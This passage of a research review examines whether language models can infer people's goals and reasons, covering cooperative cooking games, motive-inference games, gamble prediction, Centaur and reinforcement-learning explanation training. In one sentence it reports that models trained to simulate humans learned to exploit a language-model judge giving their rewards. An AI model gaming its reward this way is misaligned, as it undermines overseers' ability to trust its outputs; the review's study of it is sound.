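In the pilot, five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They averaged 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 when the robot didn't infer their goal. The difference totals six steps over five games, and Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance test. Average trust scores were slightly higher with goal inference (84.9 versus 81.1).

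The average probability assigned to the correct picture rose after each update, but the robot updated only once every two steps, so a typical game had two updates. The robot also listened to people, who could suggest where to put a piece, so the rise may not have come from their actions alone. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the model can infer a goal from behaviour.

All the hypotheses in both systems are goals. The same method could compare reasons, such as whether someone put a piece down to complete their own picture or to leave space for the robot. As in the onion example, this would work only if the reasons were among the hypotheses and predicted different behaviour.

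### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

An agent may know that its partner has started chopping vegetables and still keep heading for the chopping board to do the same job. In the 2025 position paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is answering questions about a partner or predicting their actions, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to the partner. The search-task study tests only the literal kind. Saad and colleagues tested both to some extent, since they scored plans as well as goals, but the principal never reacted to what the agent did.

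A model can understand its partner correctly and still fail to help. In one of Saad and colleagues' scenarios, the principal needed two red keys. DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearer one and wrongly claimed that walls made the other inaccessible. A better understanding of the principal wouldn't have fixed this error, because the model had failed to plan a route.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues measured the gap directly in a version of *Overcooked* (*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, August 2026). In their agent, a tracker that is not a language model works out which task the partner is doing, such as chopping or washing up. It compares the partner's moves with those the agent would make for each task, then applies Bayes' rule. The language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, only decides what the agent should do next.

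The agent also uses the tracker to decide when to request a new plan from the language model. For example, if the tracker has had high confidence for a while that the partner is chopping, and the partner then makes moves that would be very unlikely for someone chopping, the agent drops its current task and replans. It doesn't do this if it has only just replanned, or if the tracker's confidence was low to begin with, because one odd move may mean nothing.

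Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, an earlier system in which a language model plans without this trigger. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's current task about equally often (79% and 78%). But when ProAgent had identified the task correctly, it still chose or continued something that didn't fit 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. The gap was smaller in a ring-shaped kitchen (38% and 28%) and smallest in Forced Coordination (47% and 42%).

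They also tried removing parts of the agent. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the average reward was 1,080 without the tracker's estimate and 1,190 when the language model only read the estimate in its prompt. It was 1,405 when the estimate only triggered replanning, and 1,533 with both. Rewards varied widely between games, and the ranking of these versions differed in some other settings. Still, the results suggest that telling a model what its partner is doing isn't enough to make it respond in time.

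The partners were trained programs, each with a preference for certain tasks. They had no reasons in the ordinary sense, and the agent inferred only what they were doing.

### When the partner adapts too

People also adjust to their partners, which makes functional success harder to interpret. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *NestRL*, using a kitchen game where two cooks have to agree on a salad without talking. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and neither cook can reach the other's side. They play five games in a row, so each can learn from what the other did in earlier games.

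Biswas and colleagues mainly wanted to test a new way to train agents. They first trained a set of partners to adapt to cooks who always make the same salad, then trained the final agent, NestRL, with those partners. For comparison, they ran GPT-6.1, the newest model in any of these studies, in ProAgent. It received a description of the kitchen and a summary of the earlier games, but no training on the task. The table shows how often each agent delivered a salad with partners that NestRL hadn't met in training.

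| Partner | GPT-6.1 | NestRL |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts and can make every salad | 89% | 82% |
| Adapts but can make only two of the six salads | 33% | 77% |

GPT-6.1 succeeded every time with partners who always made the same salad. It only had to see which ingredient the partner picked up and fetch the other one.

The 89% is weaker evidence that GPT-6.1 can read a partner, because these partners had learned to wait, see what the other cook did, and follow. GPT-6.1 could choose a salad, start making it and let the partner adapt. An agent can therefore succeed without reading its partner if the partner can easily tell what the agent is doing.

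That strategy fails when the partner can't make the chosen salad. A blind choice would suit the partner one time in three, and GPT-6.1 succeeded about that often overall. But its success rate rose from 16% in the first game to 46% in the fifth, so it apparently learned something about what its partner could do, though slowly.

NestRL had an advantage because it had trained with partners of this kind. Five other trained agents, which had practised only with cooks who never adapted, succeeded between 28% and 41% of the time, much like GPT-6.1. The NestRL agent had learned to test its partner by picking up an ingredient and holding it while watching for a reaction. The partner typically fetched an ingredient of its own after 12 steps if it could use the one the agent was holding, and after 29 steps if it couldn't.

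NestRL also played with 25 people, who could make every salad. It delivered a salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52% for PACE, the strongest of the other trained agents. GPT-6.1 didn't play with people, so its results show only how it coordinates with programs.

### What this says about reasons

Success on a literal test shows that a model can name something the partner believes or wants, but the partner may hold that belief without acting on it, as with the two cooks who both think the corridor is about to be blocked. Success on a functional test is evidence of a useful ability, but an agent can succeed by taking the lead, choosing an action that suits several goals, or reacting quickly to the partner, all without knowing why the partner acted.

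Functional tests could reveal more if partners acted alike for different reasons. Suppose GPT-6.1 is holding a carrot and its partner picks up a tomato, the other ingredient of the same salad. The partner may be following GPT-6.1's lead, or it may be unable to make anything without tomatoes. If GPT-6.1 switches to lettuce, a partner that is following its lead will probably fetch an onion to go with the lettuce, but one that needs tomatoes won't.

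Biswas and colleagues never mixed the two kinds of partner, so GPT-6.1 didn't have to tell them apart. They asked it to predict its partner's intention before each new plan, but scored only whether the salad was delivered. An experiment with both kinds of partner could also score those predictions and test whether GPT-6.1 reaches for the lettuce when its partner's intention is unclear.

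## Does a model that predicts people's choices also know their reasons?

Several experiments separately measure how well a model predicts people's choices and how well it identifies what produced them. The participants choose between gambles, rate sunscreens or play short games for points, without needing a partner's help. The results may therefore not carry over to collaborative tasks such as cooking in a shared kitchen, where a cook's reasons depend partly on what the partner is about to do. But in the simpler experiments, researchers can change one consideration at a time and see whether the choice changes.

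### Greedy and cautious players

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several recent open and commercial models on two games from psychology. In the Social Prediction Game, the model predicts a player's choices over a series of rounds. The Inspection Game then tests whether the model can apply what it learned about that player to a different situation. Van Baar and colleagues (2021) had studied how people make such predictions, in four studies with 501 participants in all.

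In each round, the player and an anonymous opponent both decide whether to cooperate or defect. A later study with younger participants, *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, describes the choice more simply as sharing coins or keeping them. If both share, each gets 10, and if both keep, each gets 5. If only one of them shares, the amounts vary from round to round. A greedy player goes for the largest amount on offer, while a cautious player avoids the smallest. With some typical amounts, they would choose as follows:

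| Only you share: you get | Only you keep: you get | Greedy player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | Shares | Shares |
| 7 | 12 | Keeps | Shares |
| 3 | 8 | Shares | Keeps |
| 3 | 12 | Keeps | Keeps |

Both players share in half the rounds, so counting how often they share doesn't tell them apart. But anyone who has worked out a player's motive can predict what the player will do with new amounts. In the human experiments, the player was a program that followed a fixed motive, so its true motive was known. That motive also produced its choices, so this game comes closer to testing reasons than the search task or the game of doors and keys.

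The models predicted players with human motives almost as accurately as people did, but their accuracy didn't improve over the rounds. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise patterns in what the players did.

A model can be accurate without learning anything about the player, because the greedy and cautious players make the same choices in the first and last rows of the table. Someone who assumes that everybody is greedy will be right about every choice of the greedy player and half the choices of the cautious one, an average of 75%. In one of the human experiments, people averaged about 72% with these two players (87% for the greedy one and 56% for the cautious one). A fixed assumption could therefore match human accuracy. Nobody has shown that the models relied on one, but it would explain why they did well from the start and never improved.

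An eye-tracking experiment provides better evidence that people inferred the motive. Participants gradually looked more at the amount that mattered to the player they were watching, and most of this change came in the first eight rounds.

In the Inspection Game, an employer can pay to check whether an employee is working. A greedy employee will shirk, hoping to be paid without working, while a cautious one will work for fear of losing the wage. People who had first watched a player in the prediction game would pay an average of $20.10 to inspect the greedy player and $15.11 to inspect the cautious one. The models did not apply a player's motive to the new game in this way. They may never have inferred the motive, or they may have inferred it without seeing what it implied for an employee. Their failure to improve in the prediction game makes the first explanation more likely. Asking a model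 to name the motive between the two games would help to show which explanation is right.

Shrestha and colleagues suggest that language models may lack reasoning capabilities, a stronger claim than these results support. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and people played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to three different depths. The simplest program didn't try to predict its opponent, and the most sophisticated took into account that its opponent was trying to predict it. GPT-5 adapted well to each program and did better than people.

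In another version of the Inspection Game, the model was the employee and played 150 rounds against a program that adapted to it. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points, not significantly different from what people earned. Three older models earned between 14.2 and 18.5 points. When they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, their scores rose to 27.8 for GPT-4.1, 25.1 for DeepSeek and 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

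However, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse, yet both models earned more. The instruction may have helped by making the models change their choices more often, since groups that switched more tended to earn more. A better score in a game against someone therefore doesn't prove that the model has understood them.

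At least one recent model can therefore learn from an opponent's moves, so the failure to improve over rounds doesn't occur in every model and game. But the rock-paper-scissors opponents all had the same goal and differed in how deeply they reasoned. Sohail and colleagues also didn't test whether GPT-5 could apply what it had learned about an opponent to a different game.

### Predicting gambles

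A model can also predict people fairly well with a wrong theory of how they decide. Suppose one gambling machine always pays $5, and another pays $12 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher expected value (the average payout over many plays), at $6 against $5. Many people would still take the certain $5.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict choices of this kind. They used 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The table shows how closely two of the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

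| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

When the models reasoned step by step, they nearly always predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value, but people did so much less consistently. This error was generally larger in more capable models. The correlation with expected value was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, and 0.80 for Llama-3-70B.

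When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions also correlated better with people's choices, even though the reasoning described people as calculating expected values. This can happen because people often choose the gamble with the higher expected value, though not always for that reason. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the models' account of people had improved too.

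The prompt may have encouraged the mistake, because a model might take the phrase "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which described the person's choice, as an instruction to calculate. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since the prompts that produced immediate answers also contained it. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose. Its predictions for monkeys were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

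People might have made similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the same choices, but they cite earlier research in which people underestimated how much risk affected others. So the study shows that these models, all now superseded, misjudged how people gamble, but not whether a person would have done better.

### Agreeing with an observer

Their second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. It used 47 choices from an earlier study, each between groups of sweets. Participants in that study had ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, picking a single red sweet over a bag with a blue one and a green one is better evidence of liking red than picking it over the blue one alone. The models compared all 1,081 pairs of choices, and Liu and colleagues turned these comparisons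 into a ranking.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. The correlation was 0.87 in a version where people had to choose which electric shocks to receive. GPT-4o was much better at interpreting choices as people do than at predicting what people would choose. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because both people and models interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational.

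This experiment used observers' opinions as the ground truth and did not measure how much the choosers liked the sweets. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that GPT-4o agreed with the observers, but not that either was right about the choosers.

Suppose an observer has no idea whether someone prefers red or blue sweets, and sees them take a red one. If people take their favourite 95% of the time, the probability that this person prefers red is 0.95, and if they take it only 70% of the time, the probability is 0.70. Two observers who both assume 95% will agree with each other, but both will be too confident if the correct figure is 70%. Comparing rankings could easily fail to reveal this, because an observer can be too confident about every choice and still put them all in the right order.

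Observers can also agree on a preference that doesn't exist. Anyone who watched one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers pick the right-hand pair from a set of identical stockings would probably infer that the shopper thought it was better. A language model would probably infer the same, but their agreement wouldn't show whether the pair's position had influenced the choice.

Agreement with observers is enough for a robot to predict how a bystander will interpret its behaviour, but not for a model to infer why a cook put down an onion.

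### Three sunscreens

To measure reasons more directly, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) starts from people's written explanations of their own choices. Pandey and Jajoo showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three sunscreens: a herbal one for 499 rupees, one by a dermatologist for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. The women rated how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 to 5, and explained why.

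Two language models then checked each explanation for seven kinds of reason, including price, trust in the claims, safety, and how well the product suited Indian skin and climate. They recorded each one as +1 if it favoured buying the product, −1 if it counted against buying it, and 0 if the woman hadn't given it. For example, "Too expensive for daily use" would be −1 for price. The models couldn't see the ratings, and their instructions were not to record a reason just because it appeared in the product description.

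Pandey and Jajoo fitted a formula that predicted the rating from the product and facts about the woman, such as her age, personality and sunscreen habits. Its average error was 0.863 points on women whose answers they had not used to fit it. Adding the coded reasons reduced this to 0.625. When the formula already included each woman's ratings of how believable and how different the product seemed, adding the reasons reduced the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

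They then replaced the women's reasons with reasons generated by a language model. The model saw the facts about each woman, the product description and the list of possible reasons, but neither her explanation nor her rating. They tested this on 30 difficult cases, leaving the formula unchanged:

| Reasons given to the formula | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
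| Women's reasons, shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Generated by the model | 2.276 |

Adding the generated reasons made the predictions worse. An error of 2.276 is very large on a scale from 1 to 5, because predicting 3 every time would never be off by more than 2.

Most of the errors came from what Pandey and Jajoo call concept echoing, in which the model repeated the product's selling points as if they were the woman's reasons for buying it. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough. Her coded reasons included the natural ingredients, as a point against the product, and distrust of its claims. A model might instead treat the natural ingredients as a point in its favour, because the product description presents them as an advantage.

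A reason can make a prediction worse than no reason would if it pushes the prediction in the wrong direction. Suppose a woman rates the herbal sunscreen 1, and the formula without reasons predicts 3, an error of 2. Adding her actual objections might lower the prediction to 2, reducing the error to 1. If the model supplies selling points instead, the prediction might rise to 4, increasing the error to 3.

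The model also gave too many reasons. It listed 62.5% of the kinds of reason the women had given, but only 21% of the kinds it listed matched theirs. Its list did not exactly match the women's in any of the 30 cases, though somebody could plausibly have said each item on it about that sunscreen.

### How much the swap shows

The women wrote their explanations after giving the ratings, so some may justify the rating rather than report what led to it. Even an honest explanation partly reveals the rating, because someone who has just given a product 1 out of 5 will mostly write complaints. Pandey and Jajoo removed statements like "I would buy this" from the main analysis, but a row of minuses still suggests a low score. The fall from 0.863 to 0.625 may therefore overstate how much the reasons contributed to the ratings.

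The same problem makes it unfair to compare the women's reasons with the model's, since the women knew their ratings and the model didn't. It doesn't affect the comparison between the model's reasons and no reasons, because neither condition included information about the rating. This second comparison is therefore the stronger evidence against the generated reasons.

The model may also have had too little information. Age, a short personality test and sunscreen habits might not be enough for anyone to guess that a particular woman distrusts herbal products, and Pandey and Jajoo didn't test whether people could. In another version, a model read what a woman had said about the other two products, then wrote answers in the voice of a sceptic, an enthusiast and someone in between. Picking the best voice using her real rating gave much better predictions than averaging all three, so a suitable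 answer was often available. But a program that had to pick without knowing the rating did hardly better than averaging.

This was also forward simulation. In a backward version, the model would be told that a woman had rated the herbal sunscreen 1 out of 5 and asked to explain why. It would then have less reason to repeat the selling points, and would have to choose between objections to the price, the ingredients and the evidence.

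The study is small and covers one kind of product. The 30 cases were difficult even with the women's own reasons, so they don't show how often generated reasons would be harmful in ordinary cases. Both researchers work for a company, Kairosity, and language models did the coding as well as generating the reasons. The method is more useful than the figures, because it tests whether a reason helps to predict what a particular person did rather than whether it sounds convincing. Researchers could apply it to the cooks by coding what they say about each onion, then replacing that with what a model says.

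### The same choice for different reasons

A model that makes a choice in a person's place may choose the same option as the person but weigh the options differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested this by giving 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one.

They started from a theory of how context affects people. Someone buying jam in a farm shop is likely to think of it as a treat, and someone in a convenience store as a staple. According to the theory, treating it as a luxury makes people care more about quality and less about price. It describes the value of a jar as

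value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

and the context changes the two weights. The models read prompts that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase, for example by saying that the buyer had recently earned a small reward. Every model chose the expensive product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often. On this evidence alone, they responded to context as people do.

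Sun and colleagues then varied the price and the quality separately to estimate how much weight each model gave them. They could do this for 50 combinations of ten models and five kinds of prompt. The suggestion of a treat made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts, in only 26% of these combinations. Both changes went the opposite way in 12%, and only one matched the theory in the remaining 62%. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the other, both would have matched in about 25%.

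A small calculation shows how the choices can match while the weights don't. Say the fancy jam is 4 units better than the plain one and costs 5 units more. With both weights at 1, the difference in value is 4 − 5 = −1, so the buyer takes the plain jam. Now suggest a treat to two buyers:

- The first changes the weights to 1.5 for quality and 0.5 for price. The difference becomes 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and this buyer takes the fancy jam.
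- The second keeps the old weights but adds a bonus of 4.5 to anything fancy. The difference is again 3.5, with the same result.

If the price gap then rises to 10, the first buyer still prefers the fancy jam (6 − 5 = 1), but the second goes back to the plain one (4 − 10 + 4.5 = −1.5). A shop that used the second buyer's choices to predict the first buyer's would predict correctly before the gap widened and wrongly afterwards.

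The prompts had more effect when a model was undecided and less when the product was obviously a luxury or a necessity, so the models were not simply adding a fixed bonus. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the models sort purchases into categories, as the theory says people do. They add that similar behaviour would not show that models and people share a mechanism, because other theories could predict it too.

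The comparison also depends on the theory being right about people, since no human participants answered the same questions. A model that chooses jam differently from a person might still describe accurately how people choose it. The results are mainly a problem for proxies that ask the model what it would do itself. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a formula to choices in a betting task and also found differences from people. Some models were more risk-averse and others more risk-seeking, and all distorted probabilities more than people did.

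Other researchers are more optimistic about inferring motives from matching behaviour. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a project that looks for instructions to make a language model play economic games as people do, then uses those instructions to describe human motives. In one game, the Dictator Game, a player decides how much money to share with someone who has no say. An instruction to be fair and an instruction to avoid looking selfish might both make the model give away half. An instruction that works therefore suggests a possible motive, but researchers would need another situation to distinguish between these two, such as one where nobody can find out who gave what.

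### Predicting enough different situations

In each of these cases, the wrong account of a person's reasons leads to a wrong prediction once someone tests the right situation. The prediction about the second jam buyer fails when the price rises, and a model that assumes everyone is greedy mispredicts a cautious player. One could therefore object that if a model predicted a person's choices correctly in enough different situations, it is hard to see what it would still be missing about their reasons.

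*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It considers an agent that has to make good decisions after someone changes the environment. The agent's regret is how much worse it does than the best possible decision. The paper proves that if regret stays small over a large enough set of changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of what produces the data it sees. The proof recovers this model from the agent's decisions under the different changes. If those decisions are always the best possible, the recovered model is exact.

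In the cook example, the agent would be a language model predicting the cook's choices, and its regret would come from wrong predictions. If it keeps predicting correctly when experimenters move the partner, clear the corridor or have a soup ready, its predictions must contain information about which of these makes the cook put the onion down. Knowing this is a large part of knowing the cook's reasons.

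Some experimental evidence links predicting people's choices to responding to the same things they do. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, used language models to help predict human decisions in repeated persuasion games. The predictions improved substantially when the models' choices depended on the game's history in a similar way to people's.

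The objection is right in principle, but its requirement is hard to meet because the theorem covers a large set of changes rather than many similar examples. If ten details of a kitchen can each take two values, there are 1,024 possible scenes, and most recorded games will contain only a few of them. The scenes that would expose a wrong account of a player's reasons may be among the rarest.

Even perfect prediction wouldn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed cook, who is trying to prevent soup from being served, but few people would take that possibility seriously. A more practical difficulty is that a model might have the right information and not use it when asked for an explanation. The theorem covers only what someone could recover from the agent's decisions, so it doesn't establish what the agent would write about them.

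Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are consistent. They described a character, Jason, who can take fruit from a nearby box or from a basket 50 steps away. They varied what he believed each held, what each really held and which fruits he liked, then asked GPT-4o which one he would open. Of the simple rules they compared with its 243 answers, one that combined his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking matched best.

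Muchovej and colleagues then replaced the fruit with films and the walk with a wait, so that Jason could see one film in 5 minutes or another in 90. The logic was the same, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer his beliefs and desires from his actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the settings, but those about desires at only 0.18. They also checked whether the mental states that GPT-4o inferred from an action would lead it to predict the same action, and found that they often didn't.

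This last check tests only whether the model's explanations agree with its own predictions, so it doesn't depend on what any real person would do. The comparison between fruit and films is less convincing. Walking 50 steps takes little effort, while waiting another 85 minutes for a film is a serious inconvenience, so a sensible person might also answer differently. The desires were hard to infer as well, because under the human-like rule Jason goes to the box in 85% of cases, which is weak evidence of what he likes. GPT-4o, which Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024, is also an old model. A newer one might well do better, and the same checks would show whether its explanations had improved along with its predictions.

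## Can a model be trained to explain human decisions?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave a model a prompt and scored its answer. Another approach is to train a model on records of what people chose, then test whether it can also explain those choices. The best-known attempt produced a model that predicts choices very well but gives no reasons for them.

### Centaur and its critics

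Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe a model called Centaur. They fine-tuned, or further trained, Meta's open language model Llama on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They wrote each experiment out as text. In one, participants decide whether to plant trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and the text records each tree, the key the participant pressed and the resulting points. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices in the text, such as which key came next.

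Cognitive scientists usually build a separate model for each task from a theory of how people do it. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*. That article values the dataset but disputes that Centaur contributes much to a theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a move towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's supporters treat similar behaviour as evidence of a similar mind without defending that assumption. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that some of Centaur's behaviour isn't similar to people's, since it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times.

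Other critics suspect that Centaur takes shortcuts. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that it still did much better than the cognitive models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and changed the text in three ways:

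- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after each of the first two changes, and on two of the four when given only the choices. Ding told Live Science that a student who overprepares for an exam may likewise learn to guess the answers without understanding the material.

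The instruction to output J is a weak test. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants did, and no participant received that instruction, so ignoring it was arguably correct. The test in which the model sees only the choices is more informative. If people tend to repeat their last choice, or to alternate, a model can predict the next one without any information about the task. That tendency is real, but it doesn't explain why they chose a particular tree. Centaur did use the rest of the text as well, since it predicted choices significantly better with the original version than with any of the changed ones.

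Binz defended Centaur in The New York Times (2025) when the article came out, before these tests. In an earlier experiment, people who watched games similar to rock-paper-scissors could work out the players' strategies, but struggled when an equation generated the moves. Centaur also predicted human players better than artificial ones, and Binz takes this as a sign that it has picked up something important about human cognition. But a model trained on millions of human choices would probably predict human players better however it worked.

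Centaur can help researchers find explanations, even though it doesn't supply any. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with data from an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They showed records of the choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there's a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but not as well as Centaur.

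They then used Centaur to find where the formula failed, by looking at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but that a more reliable expert had liked. A new formula that weighed both considerations together fitted as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

The University of Michigan project on economic games also produces candidate explanations, but without training the model.

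### Rewarding a model for good predictions

Zhu and Xie, who had both worked on the shortcut criticism, tried to get predictions and explanations from the same model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. They started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It works like this:

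1. The model reads a choice between two options. For example, option A is $27 for certain, and option B is a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92.
2. It writes 12 different answers. Each one reasons step by step, then predicts what share of people will choose each option.
3. Each answer earns 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares for option B. It can earn up to 0.5 more for its format, which includes putting the reasoning before the prediction.
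4. Training makes the answers that earned more than the average of the 12 more likely, and the others less likely. This applies to the reasoning as well as the prediction.

About 71% of people chose option B in this example. Suppose the model gave only three answers, predicting 50%, 65% and 80%. Without the format bonus, their rewards would be 0.79, 0.94 and 0.91, an average of 0.88. Training would discourage the first answer, which scored 0.09 below the average, and encourage the other two, which scored 0.06 and 0.03 above it.

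Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 13,102 problems and tested it on another 1,462. For comparison, they trained copies of it to give predictions without reasoning, by ordinary fine-tuning and by Centaur's method. They also repeated everything with Gemma-2-2B, a smaller and weaker model. The table shows the mean squared error on the test problems:

| Training | Qwen (7 billion) | Gemma (2 billion) |
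|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.0144 | 0.0162 |
| Centaur's method, no reasoning | 0.0155 | 0.0163 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 0.0148 | 0.0526 |

The three Qwen results don't differ significantly. An error of 0.0148 means predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Before training, Qwen's predictions were off by about 26 points when it reasoned step by step. The best specialised network from earlier research, which takes the sums and probabilities directly as input instead of a description, was off by about 11.

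So the reasoning didn't make Qwen's predictions worse, but it needed 80 hours on four processors, while each of the other methods needed about five hours on one older processor. Most of the reasoning was about expected value and people's dislike of risk. Liu and colleagues had found that models reasoning step by step predicted that people would choose the higher expected value almost every time, but Qwen apparently learned from training on real choices how often people choose otherwise.

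### Testing the written reasons

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the predictions depended on the reasoning by swapping the reasoning between the trained and untrained versions of Qwen. They removed the final prediction from each response, gave the remaining text to the other version and had it finish the answer. The untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when it was given the trained model's reasoning. Giving the trained model the untrained model's reasoning raised its error from 0.0148 to 0.0695, which removed nearly all the benefit of training.

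This is good evidence that the text determines the prediction. Reasoning from the two models trained without it did not help the untrained model (0.0785 and 0.0728). But the swap can't show which part of the text matters. Zhu and colleagues removed only the formal prediction at the end, and the remaining reasoning often states which option people will prefer. The other model may have just turned that conclusion into a number. A stricter test would remove the conclusion too, or change one reason and see whether the prediction changes to match.

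Zhu and colleagues also replaced the human choices with artificial ones that followed a known rule, so they knew the correct explanation. In one version, the choice was always the option with the higher expected value. The model's reasoning soon consisted mostly of calculating and comparing expected values, although it still occasionally included references to risk aversion.

In another version, the artificial people preferred options with fewer possible outcomes, regardless of the amounts and probabilities. If one option had a single outcome and the other had two, two-thirds of them chose the simpler one. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. It also mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity, the true explanation, only rose from about 16th to about 6th among the psychological effects in its reasoning.

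Some of those others may have been close to the truth, since an option with only one outcome is also certain. Zhu and colleagues think the problem was partly due to the prompt, which still said that the choices were human. Even so, this is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can learn to predict a choice without learning to name the main reason for it. It also makes the explanations of the real choices harder to interpret. Expected value and risk aversion each made up about 29% to 36% of the effects the model mentioned, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour, but how often a model mentions a reason is poor evidence of how much that reason mattered to people.

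Gemma could learn to predict people's choices when it didn't have to reason, but when it did, its predictions were typically off by about 23 percentage points. Its reasoning rarely included expected values. A model may therefore be able to learn a pattern in people's choices without being able to put it into words.

Zhu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas the model already has. They doubt that a model would have come up with prospect theory, an influential account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities, if it had been trained before psychologists proposed the theory. This matters for anyone whose reasons are unusual, because a model that lacks the right explanation will have to give a familiar one instead.

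### What the reward leaves open

The reward depends on the prediction and the format, so the reasoning only has to lead to an accurate prediction. In early attempts, the model calculated the two expected values for every problem and then predicted 50%, the most common share in the dataset, which explained none of the data. Rewarding more varied predictions didn't fix this. The model stopped doing it when Zhu and colleagues changed how much weight each problem had in training.

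They also asked 20 people, mostly researchers and graduate students, to compare the trained model's reasoning with the untrained model's. The participants found the trained model's more reasonable 61.5% of the time. This is better than chance, but the comparison measures only how plausible the reasoning sounds. GPT-4.1's ratings of the answers rose slightly early in training and then levelled off, while the predictions kept improving until near the end of training.

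A larger limitation is that the model predicts what share of a group will choose an option. Someone might take option B because its expected value is higher ($31.70 against $27), because the worst outcome is only $2 less than the certain amount, or because they would love to win $92. If 71% of people choose it, each person might choose it 71% of the time, or 71% could always choose it and the rest never would. The model gets the same reward in all these cases. Its reasoning is therefore a theory of what people in general do, and can't explain why one particular person took the gamble.

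One remedy would be to reward the explanation as well. Zhu and colleagues consider having experts judge the reasoning, which would be expensive, or having a stronger language model act as the expert. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *ODYSSIM* that models trained to simulate human behaviour learned to exploit the judge when a language model gave the rewards. Their detectors reduced this problem, but even a reliable judge could assess only whether an explanation was plausible.

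### Invented reasons for real shoppers

Online shopping records show a series of decisions by one person, so they avoid the problem of group averages. Lu and colleagues had records of 230,965 actions by 3,526 shoppers, but not of their reasons. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each action and the page the shopper was on, along with some recordings of real shoppers thinking aloud as examples, and had it write a reason for the action. For someone who clicked a filter for products with at least four stars, it might write that they wanted comfortable clothes with high ratings.

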